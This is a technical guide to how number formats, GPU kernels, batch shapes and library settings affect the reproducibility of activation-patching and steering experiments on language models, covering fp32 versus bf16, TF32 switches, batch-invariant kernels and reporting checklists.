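An fp32 number takes four bytes and a 16-bit number takes two, which gives the 32 GB and 16 GB in the table. Khatri used an A100 for the fp32 runs of Llama and Qwen because their weights didn't fit on the 24 GB L4. Saved activations also take twice as much memory in fp32, but they are small for short prompts. The residual stream after each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, saved for 100 prompts of 14 tokens, takes about 0.7 GB in total in fp32.

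The slowdown from using fp32 depends on the experiment. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that inference takes twice as long in fp32 as in bf16. This is expected for text generation. To produce each token, the GPU reads every weight from memory but does little arithmetic with it, so doubling the bytes per weight doubles the time.

Patching runs often process many prompts at once, in which case arithmetic limits their speed. According to the PyTorch documentation for *torch.set_float32_matmul_precision*, multiply-and-add instructions are typically more than ten times as fast in bf16 as in fp32. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations per second in bf16 and 19.5 trillion in fp32. At those rates, patching each of the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B on 100 prompts of 14 tokens takes about 75 seconds in bf16 and 20 minutes in fp32. Real runs are slower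 than this, but the extra time for fp32 is usually acceptable for short prompts.

Converting published bf16 weights to fp32 doesn't change their values. Both formats have eight exponent bits, so a bf16 number is an fp32 number without the last 16 fraction bits, and the conversion fills those with zeros. An fp32 run therefore differs from a bf16 run only in how the calculation is rounded.

### If the deployed model runs in bf16

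Most language models run in bf16 or a smaller format when people use them, so one could object that an fp32 experiment studies a different model from the one that matters.

Khatri's measurements weaken the objection that fp32 experiments don't reproduce the activations of a model deployed in bf16. In Gemma-3-4B, the only model that allows a clean comparison, changing the batch size within bf16 moved the activations slightly more than switching from fp32 to bf16 did. A bf16 experiment that uses a different batch size from the deployed model is therefore no closer to the deployed activations than an fp32 experiment.

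There are still good reasons to experiment in bf16. A researcher may want to explain one answer that a deployed system gave, and if the two highest logits were nearly tied, rounding may have decided it. Someone who plans to use a steering vector in a bf16 product needs to know whether it works in bf16, since rounding can erase a weak vector when it is added to the residual stream. And a few models, such as Pythia-70M, behave very differently in bf16, so an fp32 experiment would explain predictions that the bf16 version doesn't make.

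In all these cases the rounding is part of what the researcher is studying, so the experiment also has to reproduce the deployed kernels and batch shapes. An effect that appears in bf16 but disappears in fp32 is poor evidence about what a model has learned, because the weights are the same in both. A sensible compromise is to measure effects in fp32 and then repeat the most important measurements in the deployed format.

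### fp16 and overflow

Fp16 uses the same amount of memory as bf16 and rounds about eight times more finely, but its range is smaller. When a result exceeds 65,504 by more than a rounding error, it becomes infinity. The next normalisation layer divides infinity by infinity, which gives NaN ("not a number"). Every output of the following matrix multiplication is a sum that includes this NaN, so the whole vector becomes NaN.

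Khatri's fp16 runs of Gemma-3-4B failed in this way. The activations after the third layer were finite, but all those saved at layers 17, 26 and 34 were NaN, as were all the logits. This happened on every dataset and at all three batch sizes. Khatri cites user reports that attribute the problem to the way Gemma scales its embeddings, combined with large weights in its normalisation layers.

When every logit is NaN, the failure is obvious in the logits but easy to miss in generated text, because greedy decoding still returns a token.

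An operation can also overflow when its inputs and exact result are both within range. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026) gives the fp32 example of a vector with two entries of 10^20. Its length is about 1.41 × 10^20, which fp32 can represent, but the function that computes it returns infinity because the squares overflow. In fp16, the square of 256 is already too large (256² = 65,536). The Mixtral activation of 7,000 fits in fp16, but its square, 49 million, does not. Code that squares fp16 activations, for example to set a steering strength relative to ‖h‖, should therefore convert them to fp32 first.

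A researcher can catch overflow by applying `torch.isfinite` to the residual stream at every layer and to the logits. The check should include a run with the largest steering coefficient, since adding the steering vector can push a coordinate over the format's limit. The check is also worth repeating on new hardware because, according to the PyTorch documentation, the same inputs near the limit can give finite results on one system and infinity or NaN on another.

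The lower end of the range matters less for activations but can affect gradients. Below about 0.00006, fp16 numbers gradually lose digits, and below about 0.00000003 they become zero. On AMD's MI200 GPUs, the 16-bit matrix instructions replace all numbers below the first threshold with zero. PyTorch avoids this in backward passes by converting fp16 inputs to bf16, so attribution patching in fp16 on these GPUs gets gradients with bf16's coarser rounding.

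Converting published bf16 weights to fp16 leaves most of them unchanged. The conversion is exact for weights with magnitudes between about 0.0000076 and 65,504, but smaller weights can lose digits.

### fp32 in parts of the model

Mixed precision uses fp32 only where rounding causes the most error, usually in the normalisation layers, the softmax, the residual stream and the final projection.

Much existing code already handles the first two. For instance, when PyTorch computes attention in separate steps from 16-bit inputs, it converts them to fp32, does the whole calculation in that format and converts the output back. This keeps the attention scores and weights in fp32, but the next matrix multiplication still receives a 16-bit input.

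An fp32 residual stream preserves small additions, but later rounding can still remove them. Suppose again that a coordinate is 20 and a steering vector adds 0.05. A bf16 stream loses the change on every prompt. An fp32 stream keeps 20.05, but the normalised vector usually still has to be converted to bf16 for the next matrix multiplication. That conversion can lose the change, because 0.25% is smaller than the bf16 spacing, which is between 0.39% and 0.78% of a number.

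The normalisation divides by a length that varies from prompt to prompt, so the normalised coordinate falls at a different place between two bf16 numbers each time. It moves by a full step on roughly one-third to two-thirds of prompts and stays put on the others, and the average change is correct. The fp32 stream thus turns a loss on every prompt into random noise, which more prompts can reduce. The stored 20.05 also remains available to every later layer. (These figures follow from the formats. They are not measurements.)

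Computing the final projection in fp32 takes little extra memory. In Llama-3.1-8B, the projection has about 525 million weights, so an fp32 copy takes 2.1 GB instead of 1.05 GB.

These mixtures leave rounding errors in the outputs of attention and the MLPs, and those errors still depend on the batch size. Removing them requires running the matrix multiplications in fp32 too.

### LayerCast

LayerCast, which Yuan and colleagues developed for reproducible text generation, does all the arithmetic in fp32 but stores most of the weights in 16 bits:

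1. The program loads the model in fp32.
2. It converts the weights and biases of the linear layers to bf16 for storage.
3. During a forward pass, it converts each weight matrix back to fp32 just before the multiplication, one matrix at a time.

The largest matrices in the layers of Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 × 14,336 entries, so the temporary fp32 copy takes only about 0.23 GB.

In a test on mathematics problems, fewer than 3.4% of the answers differed between GPU set-ups and batch sizes, compared with 2.2% in full fp32. Total memory use was 34% lower than in fp32. It didn't fall by half because the activations and the stored keys and values remained in fp32. If the saving came only from halving the weights, they took up about 68% of the memory in the fp32 run.

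With LayerCast, every multiplication still runs at fp32 speed, and the GPU also has to convert every matrix on each forward pass. The conversion takes the same time for one prompt as for 168, so it is a small part of the total time when you patch in large batches. Generating text one token at a time repeats the conversion for every token.

LayerCast suits models with published bf16 weights, because storing them in bf16 loses no precision. GPT-2's published weights are in fp32, so step 2 would round them. GPT-2 small takes only about 0.5 GB in fp32, so there is no reason to use LayerCast on it.

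### Settings that reduce precision inside fp32

A tensor can have the type fp32 even if the GPU computed it at lower precision. The usual reason is TensorFloat-32 (TF32), a mode of NVIDIA's tensor cores since the A100 generation. In this mode, the tensor cores use only the first 10 fraction bits of each fp32 input, as many as fp16 has, then add up the products in fp32 and output an fp32 tensor.

In one test on the A100's chip, TF32 multiplied two 10,240 × 10,240 matrices about seven times as fast as full fp32, but its largest error was about 56 times as large. PyTorch at first used TF32 for matrix multiplication by default. PyTorch's maintainers acknowledged in a developers' discussion, *PyTorch and TensorFloat32*, that some results had become significantly less accurate and that some programs no longer worked as expected. Full fp32 has been the default since version 1.12.

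The settings that matter most for patching and steering are:

| PyTorch setting | Default | For full precision |
|---|---|---|
| `torch.backends.cuda.matmul.fp32_precision` | TF32 off | `"ieee"` |
| `torch.backends.cudnn.conv.fp32_precision` | TF32 on | `"ieee"` |
| `torch.set_float32_matmul_precision` | `"highest"` | `"highest"` |
| `torch.backends.cuda.matmul.allow_bf16_reduced_precision_reduction` | `True` | `False` |

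The first two replace the older `allow_tf32` switches, which PyTorch plans to deprecate. The second affects only convolutions, so it matters for vision models and some hybrids but not for a standard text transformer. (Hugging Face's GPT-2 code calls its linear layers "Conv1D", but they are matrix multiplications.) The third controls the same behavior as the first. Setting it to `"high"` or `"medium"`, as many training scripts do for speed, turns TF32 on.

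Environment variables can also change these defaults from outside the researcher's code. *Precision and Accelerating*, a page from the medical-imaging library MONAI, lists two that do so, `NVIDIA_TF32_OVERRIDE` and `TORCH_ALLOW_TF32_CUBLAS_OVERRIDE`. NVIDIA's PyTorch container sets the second, so TF32 is on there unless the researcher turns it off. It recommends printing the switches when in doubt, but the printed value doesn't always show whether TF32 is on. In the forum thread *Influence of `torch.backends.cudnn.fp32_precision`*, a user found that the newer setting for NVIDIA's cuDNN library prints "none" by default.

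Multiplying a matrix by the identity matrix can show whether the calculation uses full fp32 or TF32. In full fp32, the result is exactly the original matrix. In TF32, it usually isn't. For example, an entry of 1.0003 becomes 1, because neighbouring TF32 numbers of that size are about 0.001 apart. The test matrix should be about as large as the model's own matrices, since the library may use a different kernel for a small one.

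TF32 has an additional problem on AMD's MI300 GPUs. According to PyTorch, these GPUs round down during accumulation, which introduces a small negative bias that NVIDIA's version doesn't have. Averaging over prompts doesn't remove this bias, so there is a stronger reason to use `"ieee"` on MI300s.

The last setting in the table affects models in bf16. Matrix kernels normally keep their running totals in fp32, but on some GPUs PyTorch lets them round intermediate totals to 16 bits. Suppose two cores share a sum and their parts are 20.06 and −19.98. The exact total is 0.08. If each core first rounds its part to bf16, the parts become 20 and −20, and the total is zero. Changing the setting to `False` prevents this rounding, and fp16 has a similar setting. Neither affects a model that runs in fp32.

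### Library defaults

The format can also change when a researcher updates a library. Many experiments load models with Hugging Face's Transformers library. Earlier versions loaded every model in fp32 unless the user chose another format. Version 5 instead defaults to the format in which the model's developers saved it (*Transformers v5 release notes*, January 2026).

A script that doesn't specify a format can therefore run Llama-3.1-8B in fp32 with the old version and in bf16 with the new one. By Khatri's measurements, changing the batch size would change the activations by about 1% in bf16 and not at all in fp32. GPT-2 still loads in fp32. Hugging Face's *Loading models* explains that the library uses the format named in the model's configuration file, or the format of the first floating-point weight if the file doesn't name one. Passing `dtype=torch.float32` restores the old behaviour.

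Even requesting a format explicitly hasn't always worked. For models with several parts, such as a text model combined with an image encoder, the library silently ignored the requested format and kept the saved one. Qwen3.5 was among the affected models. Hugging Face's *Honor a concrete dtype in AutoModel for composite checkpoints* fixed the bug in 2026. Printing `model.dtype` after loading would have exposed the problem.

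Version 3 of TransformerLens still loads models in fp32 by default, according to the loading function's entry in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*. Larson (2026) announced this version in April in *TransformerLens 3.0*. It adds its tools to the Hugging Face version of each model instead of reimplementing the model. The loading function also accepts a model that the researcher has already loaded with Transformers, and in that case it's best to check the format. It's also best to check it when using nnsight or pyvene, two other intervention libraries that work with Hugging Face models.

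### Folded and centred weights

Before version 3, TransformerLens also changed the weights themselves when it loaded a model. The changes make some analyses easier and, in exact arithmetic, leave the model's probabilities as they were. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* describes the main ones:

- Folding multiplies the learned weights of each normalisation layer into the matrix that follows it, so that the layer only normalises.
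- Centring the writing weights subtracts the mean from the weights that write to the residual stream. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector anyway, so later layers don't notice.
- Centring the final projection subtracts the same number from every logit of a token, which changes neither the logit differences nor the probabilities.

Version 3 does not process the weights unless the researcher calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. Results from older notebooks may therefore come from processed weights, and the same code may give slightly different numbers with the new loading function.

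In bf16 the two versions of a model aren't quite equivalent, because each processed weight is rounded to a bf16 number. Suppose a normalisation weight is 1.25 and an entry of the next matrix is 1.0078125, both of which bf16 represents exactly. Folding multiplies them to get 1.259765625, which rounds to 1.2578125, 0.16% lower. This error is stored in the weight, so it is the same on every prompt. The unprocessed model also rounds, but its errors vary from prompt to prompt because it rounds activations.

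Using fp32 avoids the problem. A bf16 number has eight significant bits, so the product of two has at most 16, which fits in fp32's 24. Multiplying bf16 normalisation weights into bf16 matrices is therefore exact in fp32. Centring still rounds slightly because it involves averages, but it does so at fp32 precision.

Centring the final projection can reduce rounding error in a model that computes very large logits in bf16, such as Pythia-70M, because it removes the large component the logits share before they are rounded. This follows from the arithmetic. Computing the logits in fp32 solves the problem more directly.

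Patching with the logit difference doesn't require processed weights, but according to TransformerLens, direct logit attribution, which splits a logit into the contributions of individual components, does. A researcher who needs direct logit attribution should load the model in fp32 and process the weights in that format. Calling the processing function a second time repeats the centring, and only reloading the model restores the original weights. With the option `no_processing=True`, the function provides the old names for the model's internal activations and leaves the weights unchanged, which is enough to run most older patching code.

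### Loading in bf16 or converting afterwards

Two common ways of getting a bf16 model can give different results. A researcher can load the model in bf16, or load it in fp32 and convert the whole model with `.to(torch.bfloat16)`. Bakshi (2025), in *Logit Divergence Between Models Differently Converted to torch.bfloat16*, compared the two on SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, using the three-token prompt "Gravity is". All 273 saved weight tensors matched, but only 35% of the logits were identical, and the logits differed by 0.076 on average. After the last of the 30 layers, the largest difference between the activations was 6.

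Bakshi found where the two versions diverge, but didn't find the cause. In the first layer, the queries, keys and values were identical, and the first difference appeared in the attention component's output. Something between those two points must therefore differ, even though it isn't among the saved weights.

The table of rotary frequencies is a likely candidate. Many models encode a token's position by rotating its queries and keys through an angle equal to the position times a fixed frequency. The Transformers library computes these frequencies in fp32 when it creates the model and doesn't save them with the weights. Loading the model in bf16 leaves them in fp32, but calling `.to(torch.bfloat16)` converts them along with the rest of the model.

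Bakshi's logits fit this explanation. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is 1 whatever the angles are, and the logits he printed for it are the same in both versions. Overall, 35% of the logits were identical, and the first token would account for 33 of those percentage points if all its logits matched. This points to a difference in the attention scores but doesn't prove that the frequencies caused it.

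If the explanation is correct, the error grows with the length of the prompt. A frequency of 0.3 becomes 0.30078 in bf16. At position 2 the angle is wrong by 0.0016 radians, but at position 1,000 it is wrong by 0.78 radians, or about 45 degrees. Converting a model with rounded frequencies back to fp32 would restore its published bf16 weights exactly but leave the frequencies wrong, so comparing the weights wouldn't reveal the error.

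It is safer to choose the format when loading, as Khatri did, and to load the baseline and the patched model the same way. A researcher who has to convert an existing model can compare its `named_buffers()`, which include the frequencies, with those of a freshly loaded copy.

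## Fixing kernels, batch shape and determinism settings

The baseline and the patched run can use different kernels even when the number format is fixed. The easiest way to prevent this is to run both with the same batch size, padded length, prompt order, attention implementation and GPU. This works because, as Gond and colleagues note, most GPU kernels add numbers in the same order for all inputs of the same shape. Some rounding error remains in the effect.

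### Matching the batches

In the John and Mary experiment, a researcher can run the baseline in the same batches as the patched prompts. With 168 patches and a batch size of 16, each batch holds 15 patched copies of the corrupted prompt and one unpatched copy. This takes 12 batches instead of 11. The last batch has only three patched copies, so the researcher fills the rest with unpatched copies to keep the size at 16. All the unpatched copies should give identical logits. If they don't, something other than the patch has changed between batches.

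The clean run, which supplies the activations, needs the same batch shape as the patched run. When prompts differ in length, tokenizers often pad each batch to its own longest prompt, so the shape can vary between batches. Padding every prompt to the length of the longest one in the dataset avoids this.

Matching the batch size may not be enough for a mixture-of-experts model, because the text of the other prompts in the batch affects how many tokens each expert receives, and therefore the shape of that expert's matrices. Keeping the same prompts in the same order helps, but a patch can still change which experts receive which tokens.

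The type of GPU also affects logits. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* compared the gap between the two highest logits on an A100, an L40S and an H100, using three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In bf16, changing the GPU moved this gap by a median of 0.063 logits, which would be 0.9% of the John and Mary scale.

The same paper reports that Llama-3.2's chat template inserts the current date into the prompt, so runs on different days use different prompts. The date alone produced differences between GPUs on up to 37.6% of prompts in runs that otherwise agreed. Saving the token IDs and reusing them in every run prevents this.

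### When only the patched run needs attention weights

A fused attention kernel never stores the attention weights, so a researcher who wants to read or patch them has to compute attention in separate steps. The baseline run may still use the fused kernel because it doesn't need the weights.

Suppose that a researcher patches the attention weights of one head and gets these logit differences (the numbers are invented):

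| Run | Attention | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | Fused | −3.55 |
| Corrupted | Separate steps | −3.49 |
| Patched | Separate steps | −3.42 |

The patch appears to add 0.13 logits over the fused baseline, but it adds only 0.07 over the matched baseline. The change of kernel accounts for the other 0.06, nearly doubling the apparent effect.

The change of kernel adds the same 0.06 logits to the measured effect of every head on this prompt. If the researcher sums the effects of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, these errors total 8.6 logits, more than the 7.1-logit scale. A null intervention would expose the problem, because its measured effect would be 0.06 logits instead of zero.

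The remedy is to compute attention in separate steps in all three runs, including the clean one. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, researchers can do this by setting `attn_implementation="eager"` when loading the model. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* points out that eager attention stores a score for every pair of tokens in every head of every prompt. These scores take up 0.15 MB per layer in fp32 for 16 John and Mary prompts in GPT-2 small, but 4.1 GB per layer in bf16 for 16 prompts of 2,000 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B.

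PyTorch's math backend and eager attention in Transformers both compute attention in separate steps, but at different precisions. The math backend uses fp32 throughout by default, while the eager code for Llama models stores the scores in the model's format and uses fp32 only for the softmax. Reporting only that an experiment computed attention in separate steps is therefore too vague to identify the precision used.

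### PyTorch's determinism settings

PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) and the library's notes on numerical accuracy describe most of the settings that affect patching and steering:

| Setting | What it fixes | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| `torch.manual_seed(0)`, and the seeds of Python and NumPy | Random choices, such as sampled tokens or the selection of prompts | All rounding | None |
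| `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)` | The order of addition in operations that can vary between identical runs | Batch size, GPU type and library version | Some operations run more slowly or stop with an error |
| `CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG=:4096:8` | Matrix products that vary when the GPU runs several queues of work at once | Batch size, GPU type and library version | About 24 MiB of GPU memory |
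| `sdpa_kernel(...)` | The choice of attention backend | Differences within that backend between input shapes | Speed and memory, if the choice is the math backend |
| `torch.backends.cuda.matmul.allow_bf16_reduced_precision_reduction = (False, False)` | Split sums and 16-bit intermediate totals in bf16 matrix products | The choice of tile size and tensor-core instruction | Speed, mainly in small batches |

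An ordinary patched forward pass draws no random numbers, so seeds don't affect it. They matter when the experiment samples tokens or picks prompts at random.

Deterministic mode, the second setting, makes PyTorch use a repeatable version of each operation, or stop with an error if there isn't one. PyTorch's example of an operation that raises this error is `index_add_`, which steering code might use to add a vector at a list of token positions. If each position occurs only once, the researcher can write `h[:, positions] += v` instead.

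Deterministic mode matters for attention mainly in gradient calculations. According to PyTorch, all its attention backends are deterministic in the forward pass, but the fused ones are not in the backward pass. Deterministic mode makes two of the three fused backends deterministic and disables the third, from NVIDIA's cuDNN library, even when the program computes no gradients. Two runs can therefore use different attention kernels in the forward pass if a script turns the mode on for attribution patching but not for the baseline, or sets it only in gradient code that one of the runs skips.

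With `warn_only=True`, the fused backends print one warning and then keep using their nondeterministic code. Deterministic mode applies to models compiled with `torch.compile` only in PyTorch 2.10 or later.

The cuBLAS variable sets how much scratch memory the library reserves for some matrix multiplications. When several queues run at once, the available scratch memory can affect which algorithm cuBLAS selects. The PyTorch 2.9 documentation for *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms* lists two settings that make the affected operations deterministic, `:4096:8` and `:16:8`. The first reserves eight blocks of 4,096 KiB, or 32 MiB, compared with about 8 MiB by default. The second reserves only 128 KiB in total, which may rule out some fast kernels.

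PyTorch used to recommend this variable in its reproducibility note but no longer mentions it there. Most patching code uses a single queue, and Cankaya got identical repeated runs without any determinism settings, so the variable will rarely make a difference. If a researcher sets it, every run needs the same value, because changing the amount of scratch memory can change which kernel is used. It also has to be set before the program first uses the GPU.

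### What deterministic mode cannot do

Deterministic mode makes rounding errors repeatable, but it doesn't make them smaller. If a patching effect contains a rounding error of 0.05 logits, the same error can appear in every run.

Deterministic mode also does not make results independent of batch size. Khatri measured changes of about 1% between batch sizes in bf16, all with deterministic mode on.

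The last setting in the table brings the results closer to batch invariance by stopping the library from splitting sums between cores. According to PyTorch, this requires the pair `(False, False)`, which turns off both split sums and 16-bit intermediate totals. The single value `False` turns off only the 16-bit totals. Even with the pair, the library can use one tensor-core instruction for 14 rows and another for 224, and the two may add their products in different orders.

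### How batch-invariant kernels work

A batch-invariant kernel adds the terms for a given token in the same order at every batch size. Thinking Machines built such kernels for the three kinds of operation that involve reductions.

The matrix multiplication kernel uses one compiled configuration for every shape, with a fixed tile size and tensor-core instruction, and never splits a sum between cores. It would use a 128-row tile even for a single 14-token prompt, leaving 89% of the tile empty. For normalisation, a single core handles each token's whole vector, even if other cores are idle.

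Attention needs a different solution during text generation, when kernels have to split the stored keys between cores. Ordinary kernels set the number of parts according to the batch size. With 1,000 keys, a kernel might use four parts of 250 for one sequence and two parts of 500 for a larger batch. A batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of each part instead, so with a size of 256, the parts always contain 256, 256, 256 and 232 keys, whatever else is in the batch. The program also has to store the new keys with the old ones before attention starts, so that the boundaries fall in the same places.

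Thinking Machines ran the same prompt through Qwen3-235B 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different outputs from the standard kernels. With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 outputs were identical.

For patching, the main benefit is convenience, because a researcher can run the baseline once at any batch size and compare it with patched runs at any other batch size. Activations saved from a single prompt also remain exact when the patching code inserts them into a batch of 16.

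### The cost of batch invariance

The reported slowdowns vary because they come from different kernels, GPUs and workloads:

| Measurement | Standard | Batch-invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines, 1,000 answers from Qwen3-8B | 26 seconds | 55 seconds, or 42 with a better attention kernel |
| LMSYS, average slowdown in SGLang | – | 34% |
| Gond and colleagues, throughput in SGLang | – | 24–36% lower |
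| Gond and colleagues, peak speed of one matrix multiplication | 527 trillion operations per second | 194 trillion |

LMSYS compare their 34% slowdown with 61.5% for the original version, which matches the increase from 26 to 42 seconds. Estimates for matrix multiplication alone differ more. Thinking Machines report a loss of about 20%, while Gond and colleagues measured 63% for the same group's kernels on an H100, using matrices from Llama-3.1-8B. They attribute the loss to hardware features that NVIDIA's library uses and these kernels don't. A newer kernel could reduce it, so the loss is partly due to the current implementation.

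By the earlier estimate, patching every head of Llama-3.1-8B takes 75 seconds in bf16 and 20 minutes in fp32. If batch-invariant kernels are 2.7 times slower than the standard ones, as measured on the H100, the bf16 experiment takes about three and a half minutes. That is still much faster than fp32, but the results have all of bf16's rounding error. Batch-invariant bf16 therefore makes most sense for models too large for fp32, or when the experiment has to match a product that runs in bf16 with the same kernels.

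### Support in vLLM and SGLang

In vLLM, setting the environment variable `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1` turns on batch-invariant kernels. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the feature as beta. It works on NVIDIA GPUs from the A100 generation onwards and on some AMD and Intel hardware. An earlier version of vLLM required an H100 or newer for this feature, so A100 support depends on the release. The developers' list of tested models includes Llama 3.1, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-2B, but not GPT-2 or Gemma 3.

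Two reports give reason to test the mode before relying on it. *Batch-invariance* (Yang, In and Zhang, 2025) reports that none of several small models was batch-invariant under the first vLLM implementation, though this result predates the current version. The more recent *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`* (monishver11) describes a vLLM test that failed intermittently on L4 GPUs with the mode on but passed on other hardware. The test compares text generated one token at a time with text that the model checks four tokens at a time, and the two should be identical.

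The flag `--enable-deterministic-inference` turns on SGLang's deterministic mode. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, the mode supports the FlashInfer, FlashAttention-3 and Triton attention backends, but with FlashInfer it can't reuse stored prefixes between prompts. SGLang also provides a self-test that runs one prompt at varying batch sizes and counts the distinct outputs. There should be only one. The test compares text, and small differences in activations often leave the text unchanged, so passing it doesn't prove that the activations are identical.

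To patch or steer, the researcher also needs hooks, functions that read or change an activation while the model runs. The documentation for both modes covers text generation and doesn't mention hooks, so their compatibility is an open question. Two features of these programs could cause trouble:

- Both can use CUDA graphs, which record a sequence of GPU operations once and replay it without running the Python code again. A Python hook would run during the recording but not during the replays. Turning CUDA graphs off avoids this.
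- Both often merge the addition to the residual stream with the next normalisation. A hook on a layer's output may then receive the MLP's output without the rest of the residual stream.

Researchers can test batch invariance in a particular setup by running one prompt alone and then in a batch of 16, and comparing the prompt's saved residual streams bit for bit. They can then check that the hook is able to change the calculation by adding a very large steering vector and confirming that the logits change.

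Researchers can also keep an ordinary PyTorch model, where hooks already work, and replace only the kernels. Thinking Machines' library does this by substituting its own versions of PyTorch operations. The published code doesn't include their changes to attention during generation, but short patching prompts don't need those. The researcher would still have to confirm that the attention code in use is batch-invariant. In fp32, PyTorch's TF32 switch doesn't control the library's matrix kernels, because they are written in Triton.

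### LLM-42 and generated tokens

Gond and colleagues introduced LLM-42 in January 2026 to produce repeatable text without the overhead of batch-invariant kernels on every request. It generates tokens with the standard kernels, then checks them in a forward pass that always has the same shape. If the last group of tokens is too short, it adds dummy tokens to fill the window.

Suppose that the model has already produced the verified token "Mary", and the standard kernels continue with "and then left". The check works as follows:

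1. The verifier reads "Mary and then left" in one pass and predicts the token after each word.
2. After "Mary" it predicts "and", which matches, so LLM-42 keeps "and".
3. After "and" it predicts "she" instead of "then". LLM-42 keeps "she" and discards "then left".
4. Generation resumes from "Mary and she".

The verifier also replaces the stored keys and values of the accepted tokens with its own. Without this step, rounding differences from the standard kernels would remain in memory and could change later tokens.

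The method adds little computation because tokens rarely change. In tests with Llama-3.1-8B, LLM-42 recomputed at most 11% of the tokens, even when every request needed repeatable output. When only one of 11 simultaneous requests needed it, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, compared with 415 for SGLang in deterministic mode and 931 in its normal mode.

LLM-42 is of little use for patching on fixed prompts, because there are no generated tokens to check. It makes prompt processing deterministic by not mixing prompts arbitrarily, which a researcher can do without it. For steering, it can make the generated text repeatable, but the steering vector must also be active in the verifier, or the verifier would replace steered tokens with unsteered ones.

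To save repeatable activations, a hook would have to run in LLM-42's verification pass, because the generation step uses standard kernels whose results depend on the batch. It may be simpler to generate the text first, then run it through an ordinary model at a fixed batch shape and save the activations there. Both suggestions follow from the design of LLM-42, but the paper reports tests only on text.

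### ReproFuse and different GPUs

ReproFuse (September 2026) aims to produce bit-identical results on different types of GPU. Like LayerCast, it stores weights in bf16 and calculates in fp32, but it replaces NVIDIA's matrix kernels with its own. Instead of tensor cores, these kernels use ordinary multiply-and-add instructions, which follow a common standard. The order of addition depends only on the matrix shapes. When a kernel splits a sum, it adds the parts in a fixed order.

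In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, the ReproFuse kernels gave identical results on an A100, an L40S and an H100 in all seven test cases. LayerCast did not give identical results on all three GPUs in any of these cases, although the differences were at most about five millionths of the output's scale. ReproFuse was also 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, because it reads the weights from memory in 16 bits.

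The guarantee covers matrix multiplications by weights but not attention or normalisation. The A100 and L40S still produced bitwise identical gaps between the top two logits at 98.4% of token positions. The H100 matched them at only 9.6% of positions because it used a different attention kernel, and the median difference was 0.000008 logits.

That last improvement hardly matters for measuring patching effects, because LayerCast's median difference between GPUs was already below 0.00004 logits, nearly 2,000 times smaller than an effect of 0.07. Identical bits are more useful for checking whether two laboratories ran the same calculation. If the inputs and shapes are identical, any mismatch in the output of a weight matrix then points to a difference in software or data. The tests compared matrix products, logits and generated text, but didn't include interventions.

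ReproFuse uses one configuration for up to about 64 rows and is batch-invariant only in that range. A batch of four John and Mary prompts has 56 rows, within the limit, but a batch of 16 has 224. A baseline run on a single prompt could therefore differ in its last bits from patched runs in a batch of 16.

LayerCast isn't batch-invariant. With its fp32 arithmetic, the first row of a matrix product changed at every batch size above one on the A100 and the H100. These changes are far too small to matter for most effects, but a null intervention in fp32 can fail a bit-for-bit comparison if the batch sizes differ. Khatri found almost no change between batch sizes in fp32, but the smallest batch had 512 rows, so those results don't rule out changes at smaller batch sizes.

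### What to record with a result

Software updates can change a result even if the researcher's code stays the same. In the forum thread *Embedding became non-deterministic in PyTorch 2.11*, a user upgraded from version 2.8 to 2.12 and found that some gradients varied between identical runs. The name of the GPU can also be too vague to identify the exact hardware. The H100s that Gond and colleagues used have 114 cores, while the most common version has 132, and cuBLAS may choose different kernels for the two versions.

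A record that lets someone else repeat the measurement should include:

- Format: the format of the weights, the arithmetic, the residual stream and the logits.
- Batch shape: the batch size, padded length and prompt order for the clean, corrupted and patched runs, along with the token IDs.
- Attention backend: the exact implementation, such as "eager attention in Transformers" or "FlashAttention-2".
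- GPU: the full model name, the number of GPUs and how they share the model.
- Library versions: PyTorch, CUDA, the model library and the intervention library.
- Flags: deterministic mode, TF32, reduced-precision sums, the cuBLAS variable, compilation and any batch-invariant mode.

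## Measuring steering effects in generated text

Rounding usually changes a logit difference on a fixed prompt only slightly, but it can change generated text completely. Each generated token becomes part of the input for the tokens after it. If two tokens are almost equally likely, rounding can change which one is selected, and all the later text depends on that token. Counts of refusals or correct answers in generated text therefore also include changes unrelated to the steering vector.

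### How a near-tie changes the text

Suppose the two highest-scoring next tokens are "know" and "have", with logits of 20.08 and 20.03. The gap of 0.05 makes "know" about 5% more likely. In bf16, a logit in this range rounds to 20 if it is below 20.0625 and to 20.125 if it is above. Three runs with slightly different rounding in earlier layers could give:

| Run | "know" | "have" | In bf16 | Greedy choice |
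|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20.08 | 20.03 | 20.125 and 20 | "know" |
| B | 20.05 | 20.03 | 20 and 20 | Tie |
| C | 20.05 | 20.07 | 20 and 20.125 | "have" |

In run B the software breaks the tie, usually by taking the token that comes first in the vocabulary. Between runs A and C, the gap before the final rounding changes by 0.07, which is an ordinary amount. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* reports that for a small Qwen model in bf16, the changes in the gap had a standard deviation of 0.084 when prompts were moved from a batch of one to a batch of 32.

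Yuan and colleagues recorded a real case with the same two words. In one bf16 run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The first pair corresponds to a logit gap of 0.125, which is one bf16 step for logits between 16 and 32, and the second to almost no gap.

After such a token flip, the two runs process different text, so their activations differ by as much as those of any two different sentences, rather than by a rounding error. Khatri found that changing the batch size in bf16 caused a quarter of runs to produce different text by the 20th token.

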